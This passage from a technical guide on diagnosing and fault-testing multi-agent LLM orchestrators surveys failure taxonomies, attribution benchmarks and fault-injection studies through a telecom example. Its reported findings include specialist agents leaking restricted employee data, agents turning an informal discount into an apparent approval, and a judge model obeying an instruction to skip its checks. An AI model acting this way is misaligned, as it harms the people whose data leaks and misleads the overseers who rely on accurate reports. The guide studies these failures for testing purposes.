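That is much less impressive than 85%. If they read the six disputed runs, they might find that Ben also used the label when a specialist left something out of its report, while Ana used it only for delegation messages. Two separate labels would solve this. Kappa is also unstable in a sample this small. If Ana had agreed with Ben about one more run with missing context, kappa would have been 0.66.

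Better definitions can greatly improve agreement between annotators. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026), two annotators choosing software projects for the study had a kappa of only 0.32 in the first round. After they settled their disagreements and refined the criteria, their kappa was 0.83.

Identifying the agent and step that caused a failure is slow even for experts. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three people label the responsible agent and step in 184 failures. This took about 84 hours in total, and the annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

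### The MAST labels

Many papers name failures using MAST, a list of 14 failure modes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts built the list by reading 150 traces from five systems. They started without preset categories and grouped the problems they found until new traces revealed no new kinds of problem. Each expert spent more than 20 hours on this.

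Three annotators then tested the definitions in three rounds of five traces each, discussing their disagreements and revising the list after each round. Their average kappa reached 0.88 in the final rounds. On two systems that hadn't contributed to the list, kappa was 0.79, which is a better guide to how well the labels work on an unfamiliar system.

The 14 modes fall into three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. The table matches them to orchestrator failures. Its shares come from the third version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

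| Orchestrator failure | Nearest MAST mode | Share | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated call | Step repetition | 15.7% | Also covers a specialist that repeats its own work |
| Continuing after the work is done | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | Good |
| Premature termination | Premature termination | 6.2% | Good |
| Missing call | Disobey task specification | 11.8% | Covers any broken requirement |
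| Missing context | Information withholding | 0.85% | Also covers a specialist's incomplete report |
| Missing context after the software cuts old messages | Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Good |
| Unfounded addition to a delegation message | Fail to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Covers only cases where asking would have helped |
| Misrouting or under-delegation | Disobey role specification | 1.5% | Covers an agent doing another's job, not a wrong choice of specialist |
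| Cross-agent leakage, bundled request or over-delegation | None | | |

None of MAST's 14 definitions covers information reaching an agent that shouldn't have it, and information withholding is the opposite problem. An annotator could record a leak as a violation of the role or task specification, but only if the instructions forbade it, and the leak would then be counted with other kinds of failure. A team that uses MAST should add its own label for leakage.

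The shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the failures found. Step repetition made up 15.7% of the labels, but it may have happened in a different percentage of runs.

They also come mostly from systems unlike the telecom company's. Only 225 of the full collection's 1,642 traces come from the two systems that the paper describes as star-shaped, with one central agent directing the others. Nearly half come from ChatDev and MetaGPT, which imitate the departments of a software company. The models include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and CodeLlama 7B, all at least a generation old. One of the two star-shaped systems, built on the AppWorld benchmark, often stopped too early, so the 6.2% figure may understate how often orchestrators do this.

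OpenAI's o1 labelled most of the collection. Given only the definitions, it matched the experts on 89% of decisions, but kappa was 0.58. Adding labelled examples to its prompt raised agreement to 94% and kappa to 0.77, though it still missed almost a quarter of the failures the experts had marked. A team that wants to automate its labelling should therefore give the model examples from its own traces and report kappa and recall alongside accuracy.

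### What developers report

A trace shows what the agents did, but the fault may be in the software that connects them. Bug reports are a better source for these faults, because they often include the discussion that led to the fix.

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) covers the 944 closed reports, out of 22,848 in 21 projects, that concerned several agents working together. Orchestration and execution was the largest category, at 22.0%, followed by memory and state at 14.7%. Within orchestration, the most common problems were coordination and handoffs (62 reports) and steps running in the wrong order or not at all (40).

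Several of their other types closely match orchestrator failures, including choosing the wrong agent, losing context, looping forever and stopping too early. In one report about version 2.2.7 of a tool called Flowise, a chain of agents stopped after the first one. A trace of such a run would show a missing call, and a tester might spend days rewriting the orchestrator's prompt before discovering that the fault was in Flowise.

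Another developer reported that events from parallel agents can interleave. If the telecom company's log lists events only in order of arrival, an error from billing could appear to come from technical support. Each event therefore needs the identifier of the call that produced it.

Shah and colleagues studied AI agents more generally, sorting 385 faults from 40 projects into 34 types. The most common causes were mismatched data formats (28.0%) and changes in other software that the project depended on (21.9%). Shah and colleagues describe a general conflict between a model, whose output varies, and ordinary software, which expects an exact format. For example, in one of the reports collected by Rehman and colleagues, a manager agent passed a structured set of values to software that accepted only plain text.

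In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8% said Shah and colleagues' list covered the faults they had met, although some asked for more on coordination between agents. MAST is therefore the better starting point for labelling an orchestrator's decisions, and the list is more useful for checking the code around the orchestrator.

Bug reports also leave out problems that nobody notices. For example, putting a card number in the wrong delegation message doesn't cause a crash or annoy anyone, so it can go unreported. Security problems made up only 0.3% of the 944 reports that Rehman and colleagues classified, but that figure is a poor measure of how often agents leak data. The reports also include feature requests (13.2%), so the 22.0% for orchestration isn't a share of failures.

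*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the agent is not always at fault. It is worth checking the raw model response before blaming the orchestrator for a missing call. If the response contains a call to scheduling that never ran, the fault is in the software.

### Why the first visible error is often not the cause

A label such as "step repetition" describes what went wrong without locating the cause. In a trace that Cemri and colleagues describe, a supervisor agent repeatedly failed to log in to a phone service. The phone agent had the required username format but didn't pass it on, and the supervisor didn't request it. The repeated logins are the most obvious problem, but a limit on repeated calls would only have made the run fail sooner.

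Finding the agent and the step that caused a failed run is called failure attribution. Consider this telecom run:

1. The orchestrator sends the double charge to technical support, which refuses because it has no access to payments.
2. The orchestrator sends the charge to billing, which refunds £42.
3. Technical support reports the broken cable.
4. The orchestrator asks scheduling to move the visit, but types account 20781 instead of 20718.
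5. Scheduling returns an error: "No appointment found."
6. The orchestrator tells the customer that no visit is booked.

The first mistake is in step 1, but it did no harm because the orchestrator recovered. The first failure that affects the visit appears in step 5, but scheduling followed its instructions exactly. The wrong account number in step 4 caused the failure.

Zhang and colleagues turn this reasoning into a definition. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, correct the mistake that agent i made at step t, and call the result τ with superscript (i, t). The mistake is *decisive* if

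$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the cause. By this rule, step 4 is the cause of the telecom failure.

TraceElephant, by contrast, moves the blame to a later step if the agent at that step had the job of catching the mistake and didn't. The customer had mentioned a visit on Wednesday, so an empty result should have looked suspicious. If the orchestrator's instructions require it to recheck such results, this rule puts the cause at step 6.

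Both answers are useful, but they lead to different repairs. Blaming step 4 suggests having software fill in the account number, while blaming step 6 suggests a better check on empty results. A team should choose one rule for which step to blame before labelling, or its annotators will disagree about the step even when they agree about what happened.

### How well models find the cause

Zhang and colleagues built the first large test of attribution, Who&When, from 184 failures in 127 systems. Teams that Captain-Agent generated automatically produced 126 of the failures, and Magentic-One produced the other 58. They tried three ways of finding the mistake with GPT-4o: having it read the whole trace at once, having it read one step at a time until it found a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the trace contained the mistake.

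Reading the whole trace at once was best for finding the agent responsible for the failure, with an average accuracy of 53.5%, while reading step by step was best for finding the step, with 14.2%. On the automatically generated teams, which have short traces, reading the whole trace at once found the step less often than a random guess, which would be right 19% of the time.

The table compares these results with later ones. CoLFA is the method from the paper of the same name (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), and LongRCA is a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps each.

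| Failures | Method and model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Best of three methods for each column, GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | Looking up steps, GPT-4o | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| LongRCA | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Accuracy on Who&When has clearly improved, though the rows aren't strictly comparable because CoLFA was given the correct answer to each task, while the 2025 figures average runs with and without the answers. CoLFA wasn't given the answers on LongRCA, which may explain part of its lower score there.

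CoLFA works backwards from the final result. It links steps where one agent passes work to another, or where the same unusual number, identifier or quotation appears. The model then receives the linked steps in detail and a short overview of the rest. In the telecom run, the mistyped account number would connect step 5 to step 4. On LongRCA, this method used less than half as much text as giving the model the whole trace, and it found the exact step in 23.6% of cases, compared with 1.1% with the whole trace. The model can choose only from the linked steps, so it can't identify a cause outside them.

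The averages also overstate how well these methods work on orchestrator failures. On the 58 Magentic-One failures in Who&When, CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 32.8%, and RAFFLES, the best method with that model, found it in 36.2%. When the same model read the whole trace without either method, it found the right step in only two of the 58 (3.4%), so a stronger model alone won't solve the problem.

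Orchestrators' mistakes are especially hard to find because many come early. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, many failures began with the orchestrator's first decisions about planning and routing. GPT-4o found the right step for 52% of failures that began in the last third of the run, but for only 8% of those that began in the first third. An early mistake in splitting the request may have no visible effect until a specialist fails much later. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that wrong guesses on the Magentic-One traces were often more than 30 steps away from the step that caused the failure.

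Agent accuracy is less useful here, even though it looks better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a guess can name the right agent but the wrong one of its steps. The telecom orchestrator splits the request, chooses specialists, writes the messages and decides when to stop, so a developer who knows only that the orchestrator caused the failure still has to find out where it went wrong.

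Some scores are much higher, but they come from tests on errors that researchers inserted deliberately. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the exact faulty step in 90.9% of such failures, but in only 27.1% of TraceElephant's natural ones. Inserting an error can itself leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined the benchmark behind the 90.9% score. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps by reading each step's reasoning separately. Accuracy on natural failures is therefore what matters when choosing an attribution tool.

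Even the labels on natural failures are uncertain. Experts read the traces and judged which step was decisive, without correcting that step and rerunning the system. In TraceElephant, their first independent labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. This measures agreement much as kappa does, but works with any number of annotators. Some of the models' answers marked wrong may therefore be reasonable alternatives.

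Automatic attribution is more dependable for deciding where to look first. On Who&When's Magentic-One failures, all three original methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. The telecom company could have a model attribute 200 failed runs, then have people read the runs in the most common group. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends treating an automatic attribution as tentative and requiring a named person to approve it before it changes a repair or a reported result.

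### Replaying a run with one step corrected

A tester can check a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and seeing what happens. For the wrong account number, the replay would go like this:

1. Restore the simulated ledger and appointment book to their state just before step 4, and give the orchestrator the same context it had then.
2. Replace 20781 with 20718 in the delegation message and change nothing else.
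3. Let scheduling and the orchestrator continue normally.
4. Repeat this ten times.
5. Run ten more replays from the same point with the wrong number left in.

Without the uncorrected replays, the test proves little, because models vary from run to run and a second attempt can succeed by luck. If the visit moves in nine of ten corrected replays but only one of ten uncorrected ones, the wrong account number very probably caused the failure. If it moves in nine of ten of both, the orchestrator usually recovers from the wrong number, and the tester still needs to find out why it didn't in the original run.

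The correction has to be small. If the tester rewrites the whole message, adds the cable and includes a request to confirm the time, a success won't show which change mattered. The correction also shouldn't include information the orchestrator didn't have at that point, because that would test a better-informed orchestrator rather than the diagnosis.

A run with two independent faults can still fail after one is corrected. Suppose billing also refunded the £42 twice. Correcting the account number moves the appointment, but the run still fails. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their definition by assuming that everything after the corrected step also goes right, which a real replay can't guarantee. The tester should therefore check the result that the diagnosis concerns, here the appointment, as well as the outcome of the whole run.

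Chen, Wang and colleagues automated a shorter version of this test. A model proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. Their tool replayed the run up to each suspect step, altered the request there to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. They checked only three steps because later ones introduce random variation and other flaws in the agent system can make the task fail anyway.

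This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more correct answers among the 220 failures. Replay can rule out a wrong candidate, but it can't help if the true cause isn't among the candidates. A three-step replay is also long enough to show whether scheduling finds the appointment, but it might not show the effect of splitting the request differently at the start of a long run.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested whether CoLFA's attributions lead to successful repairs. A correct replay wouldn't show this either, because it corrects only one message in one run. The developer still has to find a change to the system that prevents the same mistake when the next customer has a different account number.

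## Measuring how far one orchestration error spreads

Replaying a failed run with the right account number shows whether the wrong one caused the failure. A tester can also take a request that the system normally handles well, put a wrong account number into the run, and see what happens. Engineers have long used this method, called fault injection, to test hardware and networks. It measures how often a given kind of error does harm, which a collection of failed runs can't show because it leaves out the runs that recovered.

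### Corrupting one decision on purpose

For the telecom company, a test could go like this:

1. Run the request several times without interference and confirm that it nearly always succeeds.
2. Choose one decision, such as the specialist for the double charge or the account number in a delegation message, and write down exactly how to corrupt it.
3. Run the system up to that decision, make the change, and let everything afterwards continue normally.
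4. Check the trace to confirm that the corrupted version reached its recipient.
5. Record whether any agent noticed, which later steps used the corrupted information, and whether the run ended correctly.

Step 4 is easy to forget. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scheduled 16,200 faults in messages between agents, but 318 never reached their target. Those runs can't show what a fault does, so the researchers excluded them. They also sent the clean runs through the same injection software with the alterations switched off, so that the software couldn't account for any difference between clean and faulty runs.

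*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) points out that a comparison of two orchestrators needs the same requests, faults and definition of success for both. The tool described in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can alter model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. It saves matching traces of the clean and altered runs, but the tester has to compare them by hand.

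### Recovery, detection and spread

Take five stages from the telecom run:

1. Technical support reports the fault.
2. The orchestrator writes to scheduling.
3. Scheduling moves the visit and fills in the job notes.
4. The orchestrator checks the booking.
5. The orchestrator replies to the customer.

The tester changes the report in stage 1 from "the cable outside the house" to "the socket in the hall". The record of the line test still has the right answer. Four runs might continue like this:

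| Run | What happens next | Later stages corrupted | First noticed | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The message, job notes, check and reply all accept the socket | 4 | Never | Wrong |
| B | The check compares the notes with the line test, and the orchestrator corrects the notes before replying | 2 | After 3 stages | Right |
| C | The orchestrator looks up the line test before writing to scheduling | 0 | After 1 stage | Right |
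| D | The check leads to corrected notes, but the reply still promises a new socket | 3 | After 3 stages | Wrong |

The *recovery rate* is the share of runs that end correctly after the fault has reached its target, here 2/4. The *cascade radius* is the number of later stages that the error corrupts, which averages (4 + 2 + 0 + 3)/4 = 2.25 here. The *time to detection* is the number of stages from the fault to the first sign that an agent noticed it. The median is three stages, but run A has no value because no agent noticed the fault. The median alone would make a system that rarely notices faults look better than it is, so the tester should also report that agents noticed the fault in three of the four runs.

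Cascade radius measures how far an error spreads, not how much damage it does. A wrong amount that corrupts only the refund has a radius of 1, but it may cost the company more than a socket that appears in four places. The radius also depends on how the tester divides the system into stages, so testers can use it to compare only systems with the same stages.

### OrchestraBench

In OrchestraBench, Chen and colleagues first tested how routing errors arise, then injected errors and tracked how they spread. The routing test has 26 cases, and in each one the router must call a tool, run code, split the task, or reason without tools. In 16 cases, labels attached to the task point to the right action. In the other ten, the labels are missing or misleading, but the written description makes the right action clear.

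| Router | Helpful labels | Missing or misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | 25% | 20% |
| Keyword and label rules | 100% | 0% |
| Simple text matcher | 88% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers wrote the ten misleading cases to defeat rules that read labels, so the 0% follows from the design. The text matcher got all ten right, even though it only compares the words of the description with a sample text for each action. The cases were therefore easy for anything that read the description, and they can't show how well Sonnet 4.6 would handle a hard choice. With only ten cases, a perfect score is also compatible with a true accuracy as low as 72%.

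In the injection experiments, one Sonnet 4.6 agent worked through a chain of calculations with no separate specialists, and the researchers wrote five faults into its prompts. They ran each fault 30 times, then repeated the experiment with the same calculations presented as a loan approval. The second column gives an invented telecom equivalent of each fault.

| Injected fault | Telecom equivalent | Recovered, arithmetic | Recovered, loan approval |
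|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | The line test returns an error | 100% | 70% |
| Ambiguous delegation | "Sort out the account" | 30% | 40% |
| Polluted context | Another customer's account number is in the context | 0% | 0% |
| Conflicting outputs | Two reports disagree about the number of charges | 0% | 0% |
| Premature action | The visit moves before the line test has finished | 0% | 0% |

The zeros result largely from using a chain of sums. Suppose the first stage produces 48, the second adds 10 and the third doubles the result. If a fault turns the 48 into 58, the later stages can calculate correctly and still produce 136 instead of 116. Nothing later in the chain contains the number 48, so nothing contradicts the 58. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), which injects faults into a tax calculation, states the general rule that the system can recover from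 a corrupted record only if a later subtask or a consistency check exposes a contradiction. In the telecom run, a contradiction could appear in many places, including the customer's own messages, the ledger and the appointment book.

In the experiment above, the average cascade radius is always exactly twice the share of runs that failed, so it provides no information beyond the recovery rate. Chen and colleagues also varied the length of the chain from three to seven stages. Averaged over every fault except tool errors, the radius rose from 0.93 to 4.67. For the last three faults in the table, it was always the number of stages minus two, the maximum the design allows. For ambiguous delegation, it stayed between about 63% and 74% of that maximum at every length. Errors could corrupt more stages in longer chains but were apparently no more likely to be caught.

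Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the spread is partly built in. They argue that the loan version shows real model behaviour, because the faults kept roughly the same order when the wording changed. That argument is weak for the three faults at zero, since the loan version uses the same underlying calculations and also gives the agent nothing to check against. It is stronger for tool errors, which the agent recovered from by doing the sum itself. It did this in all 30 arithmetic runs but only 21 of the 30 loan runs, although the sums were the same. The telecom orchestrator has no such fallback when the line test fails.

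The finding that retries didn't help also needs qualification. The fault was still in the prompt on each retry, as if someone asked scheduling again to move the visit but gave it the same wrong account number. The finding doesn't show what happens when a retry starts from corrected information. The paper also says that retrying delayed detection, but it gives no detection times.

"Never" is too strong, because zero recoveries in 30 runs per fault is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 11%. The paper's confidence intervals for these faults have zero width because its method resamples the observed results, and 30 identical results always give the same average. When the arithmetic test was repeated with other Claude models, Opus 4.8 recovered from conflicting outputs in 10% of runs. For ambiguous delegation, Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 33% of runs, Haiku 4.5 in 20% and Opus 4.8 in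 10%, though these differences could be due to chance.

To check their own result, Chen and colleagues had a model acting as router look again at the corrupted stage, gave it the correct earlier value and allowed it to make corrections. It recovered in 67% of runs, but in only 8% without the correct value, which was no better than the ordinary set-ups. The second look therefore did almost nothing by itself, much like the code reviewers in BOBA who had no outside verdict to go on. For the telecom company, asking the orchestrator to check again is a poor safeguard unless it also gets the ledger or the line-test record to check against.

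Measuring how far an error spreads requires intermediate results. In an experiment with 20 calculations, the agent reached the right answer every time, whether it split the work into three steps or did it in one. However, the one-step version exposed only 37% of the expected intermediate results, which leaves a tester little to inspect if the answer is wrong.

### Faults in complete multi-agent systems

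In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) injected 15 types of fault into three existing systems by changing agents' prompts, rewriting their outputs on the way to the recipient, or sending messages to the wrong place. The first system, MetaGPT, passes a programming task down a line of agents with different roles. The second, Table-Critic, answers questions about tables and has a judge that sends bad answers back for correction. In the third, CAMEL, two agents work through an online shopping task in conversation. Each system ran on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, both old by December 2026.

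The main score is the share of normally solved tasks that the system still solves with the fault present. The ranges cover the two models.

| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't work | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Two conflicting roles in one agent's prompt | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague user instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust another agent's output | 0% | 6–71% |
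| Duplicated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |

Table-Critic probably does better on bad plans because its judge can send the work back, while MetaGPT hands the plan to the next agent. But the two systems do different jobs, so we can't separate the effect of the design from that of the task using this table. A cleaner test would add a judge to MetaGPT and repeat the same programming tasks. The message faults did little damage because ordinary code in MetaGPT removes duplicates and delivers to each agent only the messages meant for its role.

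In one test, Jia and colleagues told Table-Critic's judge to accept the answers it was supposed to check, then put mistakes into those answers. The system solved 71% of its usual tasks with DeepSeek-V3 but only 6% with GPT-5, because GPT-5 followed the instruction while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the answers anyway. A company that moves to a model that follows instructions better should therefore review prompt lines such as "accept billing's report as final", which an older model may never have followed.

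MAS-FIRE also separates noticing a fault, fixing it and finishing the task:

$$O = \frac{\text{runs with a response to the fault}}{\text{injected runs}} \qquad L = \frac{\text{runs in which the response fixed it}}{\text{runs with a response}} \qquad S = \frac{\text{runs that succeeded}}{\text{runs with a response}}$$

In the four telecom runs, O is 3/4. L is 3/3 because every agent that noticed the wrong socket corrected it somewhere, but S is only 2/3 because run D fixed the job notes and still misinformed the customer. When S is lower than L, a correction isn't reaching every place that used the error.

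A response under the first of these scores can't mean that an agent spotted the mistake. In the runs with an instruction to trust, MAS-FIRE counts a prompt-level response in 100% of cases, including those in MetaGPT, where no task succeeded. A tester who adopts the formulas should require a visible sign of detection in the trace, such as a question, an objection or a corrected value.

Another weakness of the main score is that the researchers ran each task only once without faults to find out which ones the system could solve. CAMEL solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks, and it might fail some of those on a second fault-free run. The score would then count random failures as failures caused by the fault. Several fault-free runs per task would show how large this effect is.

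### Errors that raise no alarm

Zhou and colleagues studied a narrower set of faults, in which messages between agents arrive late, incomplete, altered or not at all. Their 100 tasks include web administration, software repair and office work, and the models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, meaning they gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share rose to 76.2% when messages were missing part of their content. None of the failures were silent when evidence for the final decision never arrived or missed its deadline.

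An orchestrator is therefore more likely to detect that scheduling never replied than that its reply omitted something. This is a good reason to inject missing context as well as missing messages, since testing only with missing messages would overstate how well the system detects errors.

Success rates also differed between arrangements of agents. When a supervisor delegated to a worker and then judged its report, the system succeeded in 3.2% of the faulted runs. When the worker's evidence also went directly to the agent making the decision, it succeeded in 53.0%. Part of that advantage comes from the test's design, because the fault never affected the copy sent directly. The advantage nearly disappeared when the fault hit an earlier message, before there was any evidence to copy.

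In the web administration tasks, agents could recover more naturally, by looking up data again. In 110 runs of the two arrangements without a second copy, DeepSeek V4 Flash lost the result of one lookup. In 82 of those runs, a later lookup brought in another table, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. The runs weren't randomly assigned to look again, but the pattern fits the ablation in OrchestraBench, where the system also recovered when it got the information from somewhere else.

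The success rates are low partly because some tasks required a run to deliver the expected supporting evidence as well as the right answer. In one example, a run with a correct final answer counted as a failure because three required pieces of evidence were missing. This strict standard makes more sense for a refund that an auditor may examine than for a question about opening hours.

### Errors that arise inside company workflows

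In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) simulate company workflows under conditions that make mistakes more likely, rather than inserting errors themselves. They then record where a mistake appears and where it stops. Ten models ran each workflow. The set varied slightly and included GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6 and the much older Llama 3.3 70B.

| Workflow | Failure | Runs with the failure |
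|---|---|---|
| Five service agents compensate one customer | Payments that are each permitted add up to more than the customer's $40 cap | 47 of 60 |
| A reviewer investigates a vice president's explanation of an outage | The public report repeats the false claim that a vendor was to blame | 24 of 120 |
| Six agents pass on news of a possible discount | The customer's email misstates whether anyone approved the discount or asked for approval | 38 of 150 |
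| An assistant asks a specialist an employee's question | The employee receives restricted information | 70 of 90 |
| An orchestrator chooses a contract reviewer | The contract goes to a reviewer without access to company policy | 149 of 240 |

The contract workflow is the closest to the telecom company's. The orchestrator chooses among a legal reviewer, a commercial reviewer and a generalist, based only on the reviewers' own descriptions of what they can do. One clause in the contract, on where data may be stored, looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know the company's policy, and only the legal reviewer can read that policy. The chosen reviewer reports to the orchestrator, which writes a summary for an approver who sees nothing else.

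Legal reviewers scored 84.1% on detecting the clause, compared with 35.4% for the generalist, with half credit for flagging the clause without finding the conflict with policy. The orchestrator chose the generalist in 57% of runs. After that, the problem spread less often than the routing figures suggest:

| How far the problem got | Runs |
|---|---|
| The reviewer fully identified the conflict | 75 |
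| The reviewer didn't, but the summary still warned of a risk | 126 |
| The warning disappeared from the summary, but the contract stopped at approval | 33 |
| The problem passed every stage, including approval | 6 |

Testing only the final approval would have shown a bad outcome in 2.5% of runs, and the router might have passed, while testing routing alone would have shown a 62% failure rate. Both figures are correct, and the company needs both because the later stages were catching errors with very little information. The reviewer's identity reached the approver in only 9 of the 240 runs because the summary form had no field for it, so the approver usually couldn't know that the wrong kind of reviewer had read the contract.

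The 62% also depends heavily on the scenario. The orchestrator's instructions made a 12-hour deadline its main performance measure, and the legal reviewer quoted several days. In the standard version, 23 of 30 contracts went to the wrong reviewer. When Ma and colleagues removed the deadline pressure from the instructions, the number fell to 6 of 30.

Almost nothing stopped an error from spreading in the workflow with restricted information. In this workflow, an employee asks an assistant an ordinary planning question, and the assistant passes it to a specialist in personnel, finance or security with access to the full record. In the 30 personnel runs, a colleague's performance rating reached the employee 21 times, as did information about whether the colleague was on a performance plan or watch list. The colleague's pay never did, so a test that checked only for pay would have passed every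 run. The employee had no right to any of this information, so the specialists were probably deciding what to share based on how private it seemed rather than on what the employee was allowed to see.

Across all three departments, specialists disclosed restricted information to the assistant in 73 of the 90 runs, and the assistant forwarded it in 70. The three runs in which it didn't all came from one model in one department. The specialists had a channel for asking who the information was for and what that person could see, but they used it in six runs, always to ask about the business question. Ma and colleagues made the workflow vulnerable on purpose by having the assistant leave out the employee's permissions and instructing the specialists to give complete answers. A search for exact copies of planted markers found only 32 of the 70 disclosures, because the agents often paraphrased.

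The discount workflow falls between the two. A finance manager says informally that an 18% discount seems reasonable, but only a pricing committee can approve it, and nobody has asked the committee. The first agent's summary dropped the manager's uncertainty in 137 of 146 cases. The next agent had to record the status in the customer database as one of four values, none of which meant informal support from one manager. The decision's status changed most often in that field. When the database and a later summary conflicted, the agent reconciling them chose the version closer to approval in 41 of 50 cases.

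Errors of this kind appeared at some handoff in 96 runs, and in 60 of those a later step stopped them before they reached the customer. In 35 of those 60, the sales agent that decided whether to send the email caught the error. Removing that step to save a model call would have eliminated more than half of the catches, and testing any single handoff wouldn't have shown how much the workflow depended on it.

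### What injected and observed failures can each establish

Injecting a fault can establish cause and effect, because the clean and corrupted runs differ only in the fault. It also produces both successes and failures, which are needed to calculate a recovery rate. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs from the Who&When and MAST collections, a sample that can't give a recovery rate because it contains no successes. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

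The apparent recovery rate of zero in that last result was almost inevitable, because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had removed the error and finished the task, the run would have succeeded and been excluded. The figure on ignored evidence is more useful because it suggests that many systems already have the evidence they need to catch an error but don't use it. The arithmetic chain in OrchestraBench could not have shown this.

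Observed runs also contain faults that a tester would be unlikely to inject. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One failures in Who&When, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a simple text search. In the compensation workflow in EAIR, each agent made a payment it was allowed to make, so there was no single wrong decision for a tester to inject. If the telecom company lets both billing and technical support offer goodwill credits, it has to test the total credit given over a whole run.

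Injected errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones, as the word-based classifier in the previous section showed. A tester can reduce this problem by injecting errors copied from real traces, such as an incorrect delegation message that the orchestrator wrote for a similar customer.

Combining the two methods gives an estimate of which errors matter most:

$$\text{expected failures} = \text{number of times the error occurs} \times (1 - \text{recovery rate})$$

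Suppose that, based on a random sample of the telecom company's traces, the orchestrator misroutes an estimated 200 subtasks and writes 50 wrong account numbers per 10,000 requests. In injection tests, the system recovers from 90% of the misrouted subtasks, because the specialists refuse them, but from only 20% of the wrong numbers. Misrouting then causes about 20 failures and wrong account numbers cause about 40, although misrouting is four times as common. The sample has to include successful runs, or it will miss most of the misrouting. It also has to come from the current version of the system, since a new specialist that answers every question instead of refusing could turn most of those 200 misrouted subtasks into failures.

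## Choosing a repair and testing it

Suppose the telecom company has found that wrong account numbers cause more failed requests than misrouting does. It still has to choose a repair, and many of the repairs researchers have measured reduced one kind of failure but increased another. A test of a repair therefore has to cover every kind of failure, including those the repair wasn't meant to affect.

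### When not to delegate

The simplest repair is to remove the delegation and use a single agent, which can't send a subtask to the wrong specialist or leave out information a specialist needs. A single agent is the right baseline whenever it could have all the necessary tools and the whole job fits comfortably in its context.

Orchestrators have no general advantage over that baseline. In MS-Eval, specialists raised success rates by more than five percentage points for only two of the eight models. Single agents were more accurate about recent facts in *Lost in Delegation*. In the in-context prompting study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed less often when its prompt contained the whole procedure.

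*AOrchestra* tests an orchestrator that can only delegate or finish, and that creates each specialist during the run. With Gemini-3-Flash as both orchestrator and specialist, the system answered 80.0% of 165 GAIA questions correctly at the first attempt. The best competing system on the same model got 66.1%, or 72.7% with credit for any correct answer in three attempts. But on 100 software repairs with DeepSeek-V3.2 doing the work, a minimal coding agent solved 84 and the orchestrated system solved 76. Delegation also cost more on GAIA, at $0.79 per question compared with $0.07 for a plain single agent that got 49.1% right.

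Splitting the work can help when each specialist examines different evidence. *GRAPHMAS* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on networks such as papers that cite one another. The agents had to predict either an item's category or whether two items are linked. Four specialists each searched for one kind of evidence, and another model combined their answers. They predicted 80.0% of links correctly, compared with 74.6% for a single agent that received all four kinds of evidence together. For categories the scores were 67.7% and 65.6%, a difference that could be due to chance with 700 cases. All the agents ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an old model by December 2026.

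A fair single-agent baseline uses the same model, tools and search budget as the orchestrated system, and its prompt has been refined with as much effort. If company policy forbids one agent from both issuing refunds and testing lines, the evaluator can still run the baseline on simulated tools to measure how much performance is lost by separating the two tasks.

### Changing the program around the orchestrator

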